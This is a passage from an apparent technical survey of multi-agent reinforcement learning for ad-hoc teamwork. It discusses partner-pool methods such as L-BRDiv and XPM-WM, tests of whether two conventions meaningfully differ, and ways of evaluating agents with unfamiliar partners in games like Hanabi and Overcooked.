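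Rahman and colleagues call this the smallest such set, but their formal definition is weaker. It requires only that removing any policy from the set would leave some partner without a best response. Suppose there are two partners, and π₁ is a best response to both, π₂ only to the first and π₃ only to the second. Then {π₁} and {π₂, π₃} both qualify, even though the second set is larger.

In longer games, even the smallest set can be enormous, because "every possible partner" includes very strange ones. For example, some partners might cooperate only after seeing a particular sequence of ten moves. With five moves to choose from each time, there are 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) such sequences, and each needs its own response. In practice, Rahman and colleagues look for a fixed number *K* of responses.

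### L-BRDiv

Their algorithm, L-BRDiv, also trains *K* pairs, each consisting of a response πᵢ and a partner ρᵢ. It maximises the total score of the matched pairs, Σᵢ *J*(πᵢ, ρᵢ), subject to two constraints for every *i* ≠ *j*:

*J*(πᵢ, ρᵢ) ≥ *J*(πⱼ, ρᵢ) + τ

*J*(πᵢ, ρᵢ) ≥ *J*(πᵢ, ρⱼ) + τ

Under the first constraint, each partner must do better with its own response than with any other response in the set, by at least the margin τ. This keeps out duplicates. Under the second, each response must do better with its own partner than with any other partner.

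Coverage does not require the second constraint, which can exclude responses that an agent needs. Suppose π₁ scores 5 with a novice and 7 with an expert, while π₂ scores 3 with the novice and 10 with the expert. Each is the better response to one of the partners, so an agent needs both. But π₁, the response to the novice, scores higher with the expert, so the set violates the second constraint. L-BRDiv may therefore miss weak partners, as BRDiv does.

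To enforce the constraints, L-BRDiv attaches an adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each one:

Σᵢ *J*(πᵢ, ρᵢ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ [*J*(πᵢ, ρᵢ) − τ − *J*(πⱼ, ρᵢ)] + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *b*ᵢⱼ [*J*(πᵢ, ρᵢ) − τ − *J*(πᵢ, ρⱼ)]

The policies learn to raise this total, while the multipliers *a*ᵢⱼ and *b*ᵢⱼ change to lower it but never go below zero. If a pair violates a constraint, its bracket is negative and the multiplier grows, which gives the constraint more weight in the policies' training. Once the policies satisfy the constraint, the multiplier shrinks. In the experiments, all the multipliers eventually reached zero. BRDiv's objective has the same form, but it has no margin and uses one fixed weight α in place of all the multipliers.

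### Weighted Cooperative Reaching

A small game shows why a fixed weight can fail. In Weighted Cooperative Reaching, two agents each walk to one of four corners, and their score depends on where they end up:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **B** | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| **C** | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| **D** | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The best response to a partner who always goes to one of the four corners is to go there too, so the minimum coverage set has four policies. A pool with one pair for each corner includes all four, while a redundant pool, in which two pairs go to A and two go to B, includes only two.

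- **Full pool.** The matched pairs score 10 + 10 + 8 + 8 = 36. Of the 12 mismatched combinations, eight score 6 and four score 0, for a total of 48.
- **Redundant pool.** The matched pairs score 4 × 10 = 40. Four of the mismatched combinations score 10 and eight score 0, for a total of 40.

Rahman and colleagues write LIPO's measure as the matched total minus α times the mismatched total. The full pool scores 36 − 48α and the redundant pool scores 40 − 40α, so the redundant pool is ahead by 4 + 8α for any positive weight α. The redundant pool also scores higher on BRDiv's measure, with 40 + 160α against 36 + 120α for the full pool.

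The argument holds for BRDiv but not for LIPO as Charakorn and colleagues defined it, because their objective penalises an agent only for its highest cross-play score. That score is 6 for every agent in the full pool and 10 for every agent in the redundant one, so the totals become 36 − 24α and 40 − 40α. The full pool has the higher total if α is above one quarter. But each agent maximises only its own share, so a duplicate at corner A gains by moving to C only if 8 − 6α exceeds 10 − 10α, which requires α to be above one half. All four conventions can therefore persist above that value. In their experiments with this game, Rahman and colleagues ran LIPO with α = 0.25.

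L-BRDiv rules out the redundant pool at any positive margin τ, since duplicates score as well with each other's partners as with their own. The full pool satisfies the constraints as long as τ is at most 2, the gap between 8 and 6. Someone therefore still has to choose the margin, and Rahman and colleagues used a different value in each of their four games, from 0.1 to 1.

This solution also depends on agents being unable to check who their partner is. Rahman and colleagues removed information about the partner from agents' observations, which makes handshakes impossible. Suppose agents could see each other and a handshake lowered each pair's score by less than one point. Four pairs, each with its own handshake, could then use only corners A and B and refuse to cooperate with anyone outside their own pair. They would satisfy every constraint and score more than 36 in total. Rahman and colleagues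 leave the prevention of sabotage to future work, and argue that a general method should not exclude saboteurs because real partners might behave that way.

### What L-BRDiv found

Rahman and colleagues generated four pools of partners with each of L-BRDiv, BRDiv and LIPO, and trained an agent with each pool. Each agent could remember earlier games with the same partner, which it needed because the score at the end of a game was its only clue to the partner's convention. They then tested each agent with hand-written partners.

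| Game | Conventions to find | Found by L-BRDiv | Found by BRDiv and LIPO | Best scores with test partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated matrix game | 3 | 3 | 2 | L-BRDiv |
| Cooperative Reaching | 4 | 4 | 4 | Roughly tied, BRDiv slightly ahead |
| Weighted Cooperative Reaching | 4 | 4 | Fewer than 4 | L-BRDiv |
| Level-Based Foraging | 6 | 5 in three runs, 4 in one | Fewer than L-BRDiv | L-BRDiv |

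The theory predicts this tie. In plain Cooperative Reaching, agents at different corners score nothing, so a penalty on cross-play doesn't count against the full pool. L-BRDiv's partners sometimes drifted away from their corner, and the agent trained with them became a little less decisive.

The test partners closely matched the conventions L-BRDiv was designed to find. In Level-Based Foraging, for example, six of the eight test partners each followed one of the six collection orders. The results therefore show that omitting a convention from the set hurts performance with partners that use it, but they are weaker evidence about partners nobody anticipated.

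*JaxAHT* (2026) reports a broader comparison, with equal training budgets and up to 140 settings tried for each method and task. The test partners included hand-written programs, trained agents and, in some games, imitations of people. No method was best on all five tasks, but ROTATE, Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi were the strongest overall, ahead of BRDiv and L-BRDiv.

### Recognising the partner in time

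Knowing the right response to every partner helps only if the agent can tell which partner it has. In Weighted Cooperative Reaching, suppose partners head for the four corners equally often. An agent that knows all four responses and recognises its partner at once averages 9 points. If it cannot recognise its partner at all, it can do no better than always going to A or always going to B, and its average drops by 3.5 points to 5.5. If it recognises its partner but can only go to A or B, which is half the conventions, its average drops by only one point to 8.

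In some games, an agent cannot recognize its partner's convention before acting. Wang and colleagues describe a task in which two agents each grab one of two objects at the same moment and succeed only if the objects differ. One partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second, so no agent can play optimally with both. Even when recognition is possible, it takes time. *ConventionPlay* notes that an agent trained with a whole pool of partners may therefore score lower with a particular partner than a specialist would.

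Training must also find the best responses. In *JaxAHT*, the supposed best response to a test partner was an agent trained with that partner alone, but agents trained with varied pools of partners sometimes outscored it. Two partners may therefore seem to need different responses only because the trained responses are brittle.

### Which partners count

Rahman and colleagues define the ideal pool by averaging over all possible partners with equal weight. A coverage set goes further and ignores how many partners need each response, so a response that only one odd partner needs counts as much as one that suits most partners. Sarkar and colleagues' bound, by contrast, weights a new convention by the chance of meeting someone who follows it.

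Since these chances are unknown, Wang and colleagues propose preparing for the worst case. They minimise the agent's largest regret, measured against the best response to each partner:

min over π of max over ρ of [*J*(BR(ρ), ρ) − *J*(π, ρ)]

Only competent partners count, meaning those that can reach a set score with someone.

The choice of criterion changes what an agent should do. In Weighted Cooperative Reaching, going to A gives the agent that cannot recognise its partner the best average score, 5.5, but it scores 0 instead of 10 with a partner at B, a regret of 10. Choosing C or D at random averages only 5, but the regret is 4 with every partner, because the agent scores 6 instead of 10 with partners at A or B, and 4 instead of 8 with partners at C or D.

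The competence requirement removes partners that play badly with everyone, but it still allows partners that cooperate only after a teammate makes a specific sequence of ten moves. ROTATE's use of self-play starting from states reached in cross-play is meant to discourage such partners.

### The cost of a larger set

Nobody knows beforehand how many partners a game requires, so *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* adds partners that clash with the current agent until it can find no more. The agent learns a new response to each partner but keeps only those that clearly beat its existing responses. In a game where agents chase three prey, one run ended after seven rounds with 28 groups of partners and ten responses.

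Failing to find another incompatible partner does not prove that none exists. In the same run, the agent passed the stopping test after the second round, and training continued only because the minimum was four rounds. The agent had at most six responses after the second round, so at least four of the final ten came later.

Larger pools also require more computation per partner. L-BRDiv has 2*K*(*K* − 1) constraints for *K* pairs, so four pairs have 24 and eight have 112. Rahman and colleagues add that in games with more than two players, the number of possible teams grows exponentially with team size.

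Loo and colleagues tried to reduce the number of real games needed by letting agents practise in a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what happens after each pair of moves. Their method, XPM-WM, first trains the model together with one self-play agent. Later agents train one at a time on simulated games, while a smaller number of real games keeps the model accurate.

With *m* agents in the pool, each training update takes *m* batches of real games under LIPO, *m* + 1 under CoMeDi, and one under XPM-WM. In the Cramped Room kitchen, XPM-WM took 20 million steps to train its world model and first agent, then 2 million for each later agent, or 34 million for a pool of eight. If the 6 million steps in Loo and colleagues' settings cover only one of LIPO's *m* batches per update, LIPO needs 6 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 216 million steps for eight agents. On this count, XPM-WM uses fewer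 steps in total once the pool has three agents. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, however, the world model and first agent took 80 million steps.

The method also replaces mixed-play with simulated self-play games that start from states mixed teams have reached. Loo and colleagues tested this in a rendezvous game where an agent can sabotage by leaving the area, which ends the game. Agents left the area in 59% of cross-play games with LIPO, 9% with CoMeDi and about 1% with simulated games. The simulator used the game's exact rules, so the test does not show how well a learned model prevents sabotage.

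In Overcooked, XPM-WM's agents delivered 12.4 dishes with copies of themselves and 0.4 with each other, averaged over five kitchens. CoMeDi's agents delivered 9.4 and 2.8. XPM-WM's wider gap could come from more distinct conventions or from more sabotage.

Loo and colleagues then trained a new agent with each pool and tested it with fresh partners from all three methods. These are the average numbers of dishes:

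| Kitchen | Trained with LIPO's pool | Trained with CoMeDi's pool | Trained with XPM-WM's pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 7.01 | 7.03 | 7.04 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 11.74 | 8.21 | 9.56 |
| Coordination Ring | 4.48 | 3.02 | 4.04 |
| Forced Coordination | 2.21 | 5.01 | 3.70 |
| Counter Circuit | 2.75 | 2.33 | 4.66 |

The agent trained with XPM-WM's pool delivered the most dishes on average, 5.80 against 5.66 for LIPO's and 5.11 for CoMeDi's, but only because a third of the test partners came from XPM-WM itself. With CoMeDi's partners, it delivered 6.18 dishes, while the agent trained with LIPO's pool delivered 6.42. In games with 40 people, the agents trained with the three pools scored about the same. XPM-WM's main advantage is therefore more efficient training rather than better partners.

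The saving does not extend to every method of generating partners. Loo and colleagues also added a world model to a method that rewards agents for acting unlike the rest of the pool, and the score of the agent trained with the resulting partners fell from 6.25 dishes to 3.38. They suspect that small errors in the simulated states distort the predicted actions of all earlier agents, and that these errors add up in the diversity reward.

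They also warn that a world model may steer new agents towards states it already predicts well. A convention that depends on unfamiliar situations would then be especially hard to find.

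## When are two conventions meaningfully different?

To count the conventions in a partner pool, a researcher needs a rule for when two conventions are the same. Cui and colleagues want adversaries that show "meaningful diversity", but they don't define it formally because it depends on the environment and the task. For example, if the aim is to discover new gaits, two humanoid robots that differ only in how they move their arms are not meaningfully different. Researchers have used or suggested at least five tests of difference, and each gives a questionable answer in some simple case.

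### Five tests

For two policies π and ρ, the tests are:

- **Trajectory test.** π and ρ differ if the games they produce, or the actions they choose in the same situations, are further apart than a chosen distance.
- **Cross-play test.** They differ if their cross-play score is more than a chosen margin *c* below the lower of their self-play scores: *J*_XP(π, ρ) < min(*J*_SP(π), *J*_SP(ρ)) − *c*.
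- **Best-response test.** They differ if BR(π) ≠ BR(ρ), meaning that the set of ideal partners for one is not the set of ideal partners for the other.
- **Relabelling test.** They differ if ρ ≠ φ(π) for every relabelling φ that leaves the game unchanged.
- **Description test.** They differ if someone can state in words a rule that one follows and the other breaks, and a stranger can use the rule to tell them apart.

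The best-response test comes from *Who Needs to Know?* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2023), which calls two partners strategically equivalent if and only if they have the same best responses.

This test should count only best responses that also play well after every possible history. Suppose one cook taps the counter before each delivery and another never does. A partner who works well only after hearing a tap is a best response to the first cook but not to the second, so without this restriction the two cooks' sets of best responses would differ even though the tap is irrelevant. Excluding that partner makes the sets match. Lauffer and colleagues impose a similar restriction in some of their Overcooked calculations.

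### Six hard cases

The tests disagree about these pairs of agents:

- **Irrelevant gesture.** Two cooks work in the same way, but one taps the counter before each delivery.
- **Swapped colours.** Two Hanabi agents use the same code, except that red and blue hints have traded meanings.
- **Compatible styles.** Two strong Hanabi agents hint at different rates but score as well together as with copies of themselves.
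- **Fragile agent.** An agent follows the same plan as an ordinary one but breaks down when its partner's timing is unfamiliar, so it fails with everyone except its copy.
- **Saboteur.** An agent plays like an ordinary one after a handshake and throws the game with anyone who does not complete it.
- **Free signal.** Two agents see a cat or a dog and flash a lamp at no cost. One flashes for a cat and the other for a dog.

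| Case | Trajectory | Cross-play | Best response | Relabelling | Description | Sensible answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant gesture | Different | Same | Same | Different | Different | Same |
| Swapped colours | Different | Different | Different | Same | Different | Depends on the purpose |
| Compatible styles | Different | Same | Usually different | Different | Different | Depends on the purpose |
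| Fragile agent | Depends on the measure | Different | Different | Different | Usually the same | Same |
| Saboteur | Depends on the measure | Different | Different | Different | Different | Same |
| Free signal | Different | Different if partners read it | Different | Same | Different | Depends on the purpose |

### Where trajectories mislead

The trajectory test counts the tapping cook as different because it ignores the score, as finger-wiggling robots showed earlier. Newer measures have the same weakness. *Graph-SND* (2026) builds on System Neural Diversity, which gives all the agents the same observations and compares their action probabilities:

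*d*(*i*, *j*) = average over observations *o* of *W*₂(πᵢ(*o*), πⱼ(*o*))

The diversity of a team is the average of *d* over all pairs of agents. *W*₂ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If two agents steer with equal randomness but one aims 3 units further left on average, the distance is 3, whether or not the difference affects anyone.

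*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) measures the difference between two teammates as the share of states in which they choose different actions. Its trained teammates typically differ from its hand-written ones in more than half of states. That alone is weak evidence of different conventions, since the Hanabi agents that Canaan and colleagues paired also disagreed often, yet their scores barely dropped when they played together. Randomness can also inflate such measures, and *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that more random behaviour is not necessarily more diverse in a meaningful way.

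How different two teams appear also depends on what a measure compares. Tan, Tian and Denoyer (2023), in *Policy Diversity for Cooperative Agents*, trained two-player teams in a small shooting game, one team with only guns and one with only bombs. The teams never attacked with the same action, but they moved around the arena in similar ways. The Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart two paths get when followed from start to finish, was 1.28 for the first player and 0.80 for the second. For teams that Tan and colleagues trained to avoid the actions of known teams, the distances ranged from 2.40 to 4.40.

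Some recent work still infers conventions from actions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined a population of Overcooked agents in one situation, where a cook stands below a pot with an onion. Some agents preferred to go left, and others to move up or use the pot. Zhang and colleagues call these distinct conventions, but a partner might cope equally well with either choice.

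Whether the fragile agent and the saboteur count as meaningfully different from an ordinary agent depends on which games the researcher samples. In self-play, the saboteur differs from an ordinary agent only in its handshake, which is a small share of its actions but enough to identify it from the record of a whole game.

### Where low scores mislead

The cross-play test handles the tapping cook correctly but counts fragile agents and saboteurs as new conventions. Gessler and colleagues separate three possible causes of low cross-play scores: poor training, brittle policies and incompatible conventions. They built the Button Game to show that brittleness alone can cause low scores.

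In this game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has two bulbs, and the game lights one of them according to the pet. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the pet, scoring +10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. The bulb's number reveals the pet whichever button Alice presses, so the players have nothing to agree on. Ten pairs trained by self-play nevertheless failed when they swapped partners, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all ten Alices.

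The best-response test gives different results for the two roles. All the Alices need the same response, a Bob who can read any bulb. The self-play Bobs need different responses, because each guesses reliably only after certain buttons. The test is right about what a partner must do with each Bob, but the Bobs differ because of gaps in their training rather than conventions.

The saboteur causes a similar problem. The best response to it is to complete the handshake and then cooperate, while an ordinary cook needs no handshake. A partner must therefore learn something new to play with a saboteur, but that knowledge is useless if nobody meets one.

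For compatible styles, the best-response test is often too sensitive. In the dinner game, suppose one partner goes to Luigi's 51% of the time and another 49%. Their best responses are different restaurants, although choosing the wrong one lowers the average score by only 0.02 points. In a game as large as Hanabi, two trained agents will almost always have slightly different best responses somewhere. The cross-play test ignores such differences. That suits someone choosing training partners, but not the video game designers for whom Tan and colleagues developed their method, who want teams of bots that visibly behave differently.

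In the lamp game, the difference between the two senders matters with some receivers and not with others. A receiver who always reads a flash as "cat" scores 1 with the first sender and 0 with the second. A receiver who ignores the lamp and guesses averages ½ with both, so the flash affects the score no more than the tap on the counter does. Lauffer and colleagues find three groups of policies in a game like this: two opposite codes and one in which the receiver ignores the signal.

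### Can a description pick out a convention?

The relabelling and description tests both let trivial differences count as meaningful. If one cook taps and another doesn't, no relabelling turns one into the other, and anyone can describe the tap. But a description also gives people a reason to accept or reject a difference. "Stops working unless you pick up the plate" identifies a saboteur, which a low score alone can't do. For Cui and colleagues, differences that people can interpret are desirable but secondary. Their example is one robot sports team that plays defensively and another that plays aggressively.

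*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* suggests a more exact version of the description test, in which we give the description to a player who has never played with the agent and see whether it helps. In the paper's experiments, language models wrote programs to play Hanabi, with or without a guide to some conventions that human players use. The programs then played with bots trained on human games and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows these conventions and scores 21.05 when paired with itself.

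| Model | With Will-Hanabi, no guide | With Will-Hanabi, guide | With human-trained bots, no guide | With human-trained bots, guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.42 | 18.54 | 15.53 | 16.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.38 | 18.21 | 18.60 | 17.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.09 | 19.98 | 17.02 | 17.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.87 | 20.25 | 19.34 | 18.17 |

The guide raised scores with Will-Hanabi by 5 to 11 points but changed scores with the other bots by less than 1.5, so it conveyed a particular convention rather than general skill. The models already knew much about these conventions, earning 83% to 89% of the points when asked to recall them. This test would be harder to apply to a convention with no published description, such as the one ADVERSITY found against Clone Bot.

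### Compatibility does not sort agents into kinds

A rule that sorts things into kinds has to be transitive, meaning that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Compatibility is not transitive. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, Rank Bot and the off-belief agent average 12.21 points together, and the off-belief agent and the adversaries to Rank Bot average 20.21, but Rank Bot and those adversaries average only 1.94.

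Suppose we say that two agents share a convention if they score at least 10 points together. Rank Bot then shares a convention with the off-belief agent, and the off-belief agent shares one with the adversaries, but Rank Bot and the adversaries have different conventions. Any cut-off between 2 and 12 points leads to this contradiction. A cut-off of 15 avoids it by grouping the off-belief agent with the adversaries, and a cut-off of 22 separates all three kinds of agent. We can't tell from the scores which of these groupings is better.

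The same problem affects the count for the whole experiment, which had four repulsers and twelve adversaries. One way to force a grouping is to link any two agents that reach the cut-off together, and then put all agents connected by a chain of links into one group. Applied to the scores that Cui and colleagues publish for every pair, this gives:

| Lowest score that links two agents | Groups among the 16 agents |
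|---|---|
| 22 | 12 |
| 18 | 8 |
| 15 | 4 |
| 12 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 |

The experiment therefore contains twelve conventions or two, depending on the cut-off. Chains also put agents that fail when paired with each other into the same group. Requiring every pair in a group to reach the cut-off prevents this, but then someone has to decide whether the off-belief agent belongs with Rank Bot or with its adversaries.

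The best-response and relabelling tests sort policies into kinds because both require an exact match. The best-response test no longer does this once it accepts approximate matches. For example, suppose two partners count as the same if at least one restaurant is within 0.1 points of the best choice for both. A partner who chooses at random then matches one who always goes to Luigi's and one who always goes to Fabio's, but those two do not match each other.

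### How much does a player need to know?

Lauffer and colleagues measure how much coordination a game requires by counting the kinds of partner the best-response test gives. If there is only one kind, a player needs to know nothing about a partner beforehand. Lauffer and colleagues also prove that when partners are grouped by their best responses, a player needs to know only which group a partner belongs to. With any larger group, the player could no longer be sure which responses are best.

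In one example, the first player picks A or B, and the second picks C, D or E. They score 1 for A with C or E, or for B with D, and 0 otherwise. The second player can randomize among the three options in infinitely many ways, but to choose the best option, the first player needs to know only whether the chance of D is above, below or exactly one half.

Lauffer and colleagues then counted the kinds of partner in small Overcooked kitchens:

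| Kitchen | What the cooks must do | Kinds of partner |
|---|---|---|
| Locked-in | Put in a tomato, then an onion exactly one step later | 2 |
| Locked-in, with the pot blocking their view | The same | 6 |
| Schelling | Take turns on a useful central square | 2 |
| Coordination Ring | Put an onion and a tomato in the same pot | 1 |

The two kinds of convention in Locked-in differ in who fetches the tomato. When the cooks can see each other, they can wait and adjust their timing as they go. If they can't see each other, they must also know whether the tomato goes in at step 4, 5 or 6, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 kinds.

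The result for the Coordination Ring is more surprising. The cooks can walk around the central counter in either direction, use either pot and fetch either vegetable, but these variations all belong to one kind because each cook can watch the other and respond. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge matters in Overcooked only when both players must choose between incompatible plans at the same moment, which rarely happens. They suggest this is why agents can learn to cook well with people without human data, and why games with hidden information, such as Hanabi, are harder.

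This calculation covers only 11 moves and considers only partners who would play optimally in any situation. That excludes a cook who insists on walking clockwise, for example, so the result does not show that real partners in this kitchen are interchangeable. In the full-length game, Gessler and colleagues doubled cross-play scores in this kitchen by having agents practice from unfamiliar states, which suggests that fragility caused much of the failure there. But a gap of 71 points between self-play and cross-play remained.

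Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the original kitchens have few alternative conventions. A method that appears to find many conventions there may have found mostly fragile agents or saboteurs, as the blocked plate dispensers in the Cramped Room suggest. Their new version of the game, OvercookedV2, adds hidden information to create real alternatives. In one kitchen, only one cook can see which recipe to make, and wrong deliveries lose points. Self-play agents there learned arbitrary signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. They averaged 154 with themselves and −55 with each other, and practice from unfamiliar states raised their average with each other only to −17.

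Even in such kitchens, two players who can both adapt may not need to know the convention in advance. Another OvercookedV2 kitchen allows several codes, and the cooks can establish one only during the game, by seeing which deliveries succeed. Self-play agents averaged −81 with agents from other runs. Programs that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote in separate sessions averaged 172 with each other, almost the same as the 174 they scored with themselves.

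### Label-free coordination

The relabelling test depends on which relabellings count. Treutlein and colleagues give the strict version a formal basis in what they call the label-free coordination game:

1. Start with a cooperative game and give each designer a copy with randomly changed labels.
2. Each designer trains a team on their own copy, using the same learning algorithm.
3. Translate the trained policies back to the original labels.
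4. Form a new team with one player from each designer and measure its score.

Each copy must be isomorphic to the original, meaning that a one-to-one mapping of players, states, actions and observations leaves every probability and reward unchanged. The problem is to find the algorithm with the highest expected score in step 4.

Other-Play does not always solve this problem, because no relabelling connects the "repeat" and "switch" plans in the two-round lever game. Treutlein and colleagues therefore add a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains several policies and keeps the one that ranks highest under a function shared by all designers. In practice, this function is a neural network with fixed random weights. Treutlein and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this method is optimal.

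They then reject the solution because sharing a random network is another way of agreeing on an arbitrary convention. They think designers should be able to share high-level ideas but not random seeds, parameters or code. This rule is closer to how strangers coordinate, but nobody has precisely defined the difference between a high-level idea and a detail.

Another of their games shows that strict relabelling can give too much weight to a small detail. Two players try to pull the same lever in each of two rounds. If they choose different levers in the first round, one of them should switch, but neither has more reason to than the other. Treutlein and colleagues add a third round, unrelated to matching levers, in which only the first player's choice matters. This makes the players distinguishable, so the relabelling test now treats "the first player switches" and "the second player switches"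 as different conventions. Without the third round, they would be equivalent. Treutlein and colleagues ask whether there is a "Goldilocks" notion of symmetry that avoids such ties without ruling out useful coordination.

### A wider kind of relabelling

Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, propose a broader notion. An ordinary relabelling has to preserve the whole game. An expected return symmetry only has to turn every optimal policy into another optimal policy:

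Φ_ER = { φ : φ(π) ∈ Π* for every π ∈ Π* }

Here φ relabels actions and observations, and Π* is the set of policies that score highest in self-play among those that try every action occasionally. Without this exploration, φ could change behaviour arbitrarily in situations that optimal play never reaches.

For example, suppose two players score a point immediately if they both choose 0, or one move later if they both choose 1. Swapping 0 and 1 turns one optimal convention into the other, so it is an expected return symmetry. It is not an ordinary relabelling, because it changes when the players score.

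Muglich and colleagues learn these symmetries from play. For each agent in Hanabi, they first train six self-play policies. They then try 64 random swaps of two actions and, for each swap, train a network to change the observations so that the altered policies still score well. They keep the 11 best transformations and use them in Other-Play instead of colour permutations.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
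|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| Other-Play with all 120 colour permutations | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| Other-Play with 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 |

The learned symmetries prevent many clashes that swapping colours does not. The comparison somewhat overstates their advantage, because Other-Play reached 15.32 with a different learning method in earlier work, and a high entropy bonus alone reached 24.43. In an OvercookedV2 kitchen, learned symmetries raised the average cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, but the agents became more compatible mainly by giving up most of their self-play score, which fell from 162 to 28.

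As a test of difference, the wider notion could also group conventions that should count as different. Muglich and colleagues want each group to contain policies that coordinate in substantially different ways, so that an agent learns to be compatible with all of them. A transformation that swapped colour hints with rank hints and adjusted the observations to match might put Rank Bot and Color Bot in the same group, although Cui and colleagues set out to produce that kind of difference. The notion is still too narrow for the two-round lever game, where "repeat" and "switch" remain separate because no fixed mapping of actions and observations connects them.

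### Should the definition depend on the task?

Conventions that differ only by swapped colours are the best argument for a definition that depends on the purpose. Someone looking for new strategies in Hanabi learns nothing from a second agent that only swaps red and blue, but someone testing whether an agent can learn a partner's code needs both versions, because an agent that has memorised one will fail with the other. Outside games, driving on the left is a mirror image of driving on the right, but a driver still has to know which one applies. *ConventionPlay* similarly argues against methods that try to avoid arbitrary choices altogether, because social norms often settle these choices in advance when people are involved.

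The strongest objection to such a flexible definition is that it makes methods hard to compare. If researchers can choose the measure and the cut-off after training, they can claim that the 16 Hanabi agents have twelve conventions or only two. They can reduce this problem by stating the purpose and cut-off beforehand and publishing the score of every pair, as Cui and colleagues do. They still have to make a new judgement for every game, which takes a lot of work for a method meant to generate partners automatically.

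One argument for a general test is that the score already reflects what matters in a task. Sarkar and colleagues propose swapping players between teams, which a program can do in any game with a score, without being given any information about kitchens or cards.

However, a low score shows that a team failed but not why. The best-response test is a better general definition because it checks whether an ideal partner would have to play differently. It correctly ignores the tap on the counter and separates partners into kinds without a cut-off. But Lauffer and colleagues could calculate it only for very short games, and an approximate version for Hanabi would need someone to choose a tolerance. The test also counts saboteurs and fragile agents as partners that need their own response. Whether another agent should prepare for them depends on how likely it is to meet them, which cannot be determined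 from the game's rules and scores.

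## How are agents tested against unfamiliar partners?

Testing an agent with unfamiliar partners requires choosing which partners to use and how often each one plays. These choices can determine which of two agents scores higher.

### Swapping an agent into a team

Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, proposed a procedure for comparing two agents as teammates:

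1. Draw a task at random.
2. Draw a team from the partner pool that can reach a minimum expected score on this task.
3. Remove one member at random.
4. Put the first tested agent in the empty place and record the team's score, then do the same with the second agent.
5. Repeat, and add up each agent's scores.

The agent with the higher total is the better teammate for this pool, but may not be for another. For every task, each pool member must belong to at least one team that reaches the minimum score. This rule excludes partners that play badly with everyone, but it still admits a saboteur that plays well with copies of itself if the pool contains a copy.

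In this invented Hanabi example, some partners use colour hints to mean "play" and the others use rank hints. Agent X handles the colour convention well, while agent Y handles both moderately well.

| | With a colour partner | With a rank partner | Pool of 8 colour and 2 rank partners | Pool of 2 colour and 8 rank partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 20 | 6 | 17.2 | 8.8 |
| **Y** | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

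X wins in one pool and Y in the other, although neither agent has changed. X is ahead whenever more than four sevenths of the partners use colour hints.

In these averages, every partner plays the same number of games. Stone and colleagues instead draw whole teams, which favours common conventions even more. If only players with the same convention reach the minimum score, the first pool contains 28 eligible pairs of colour players and one of rank players. Colour partners then play in 97% of the games instead of 80%, and X's average rises to 19.5.

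The ranking of Hanabi agents can change with the partner. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* compares level-4 off-belief agents with programs that Claude Opus 5 wrote without a guide to human conventions. When the partners are bots trained on human games, the off-belief agents score higher, 19.70 to 18.60. With the Will-Hanabi bot, the programs score higher, 12.38 to 5.19.

Rankings can also depend on which human partners are used in the test. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared two AI agents with experts who had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Both agents outscored the experts across a varied group of partners, but the experts had a clear lead when their partners were also experts. The size of that lead is uncertain because there were few games in each group.

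### Partners from the same method and from other methods

The easiest partners to obtain are agents from other runs of the same training method. Testing an agent with them is called intra-algorithm cross-play, which Hu and colleagues introduced as a "cheap proxy" for how well an agent might play with people. Inter-algorithm cross-play uses partners trained with different methods.

A smaller step than changing the partner's training method is to change only the engineering details. Wolski and colleagues trained Other-Play agents with 22 combinations of settings, such as the type of network and the number of layers, and kept the 11 that played well enough. In Yokai, agents with the same settings but different random seeds averaged 4.89 points together, and agents with different settings averaged 4.85. So for Other-Play in this game, scores between random seeds are a good guide to how well agents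 built by separate teams with the same method would play together.

Agents' scores with partners trained by the same method are a poor guide to how they will play with partners trained by other methods. In *Any-Play* (2022), Lucas and Allen proposed testing the second case separately, which they called inter-algorithm cross-play, and introduced a training method that prepares agents for it by rewarding varied play. In *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023), Nekoei and colleagues found that agents built for zero-shot coordination did poorly with partners trained by other methods. They urged researchers to measure how quickly agents adapt to a new partner as well as how they score at a first meeting.

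Recent scores from *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* confirm that the two kinds of cross-play can diverge, but also that some methods do much better than others:

| Training method | With other runs | With human-trained bots | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO self-play | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| PPO self-play, high entropy bonus | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
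| Off-belief learning with PPO, level 6 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

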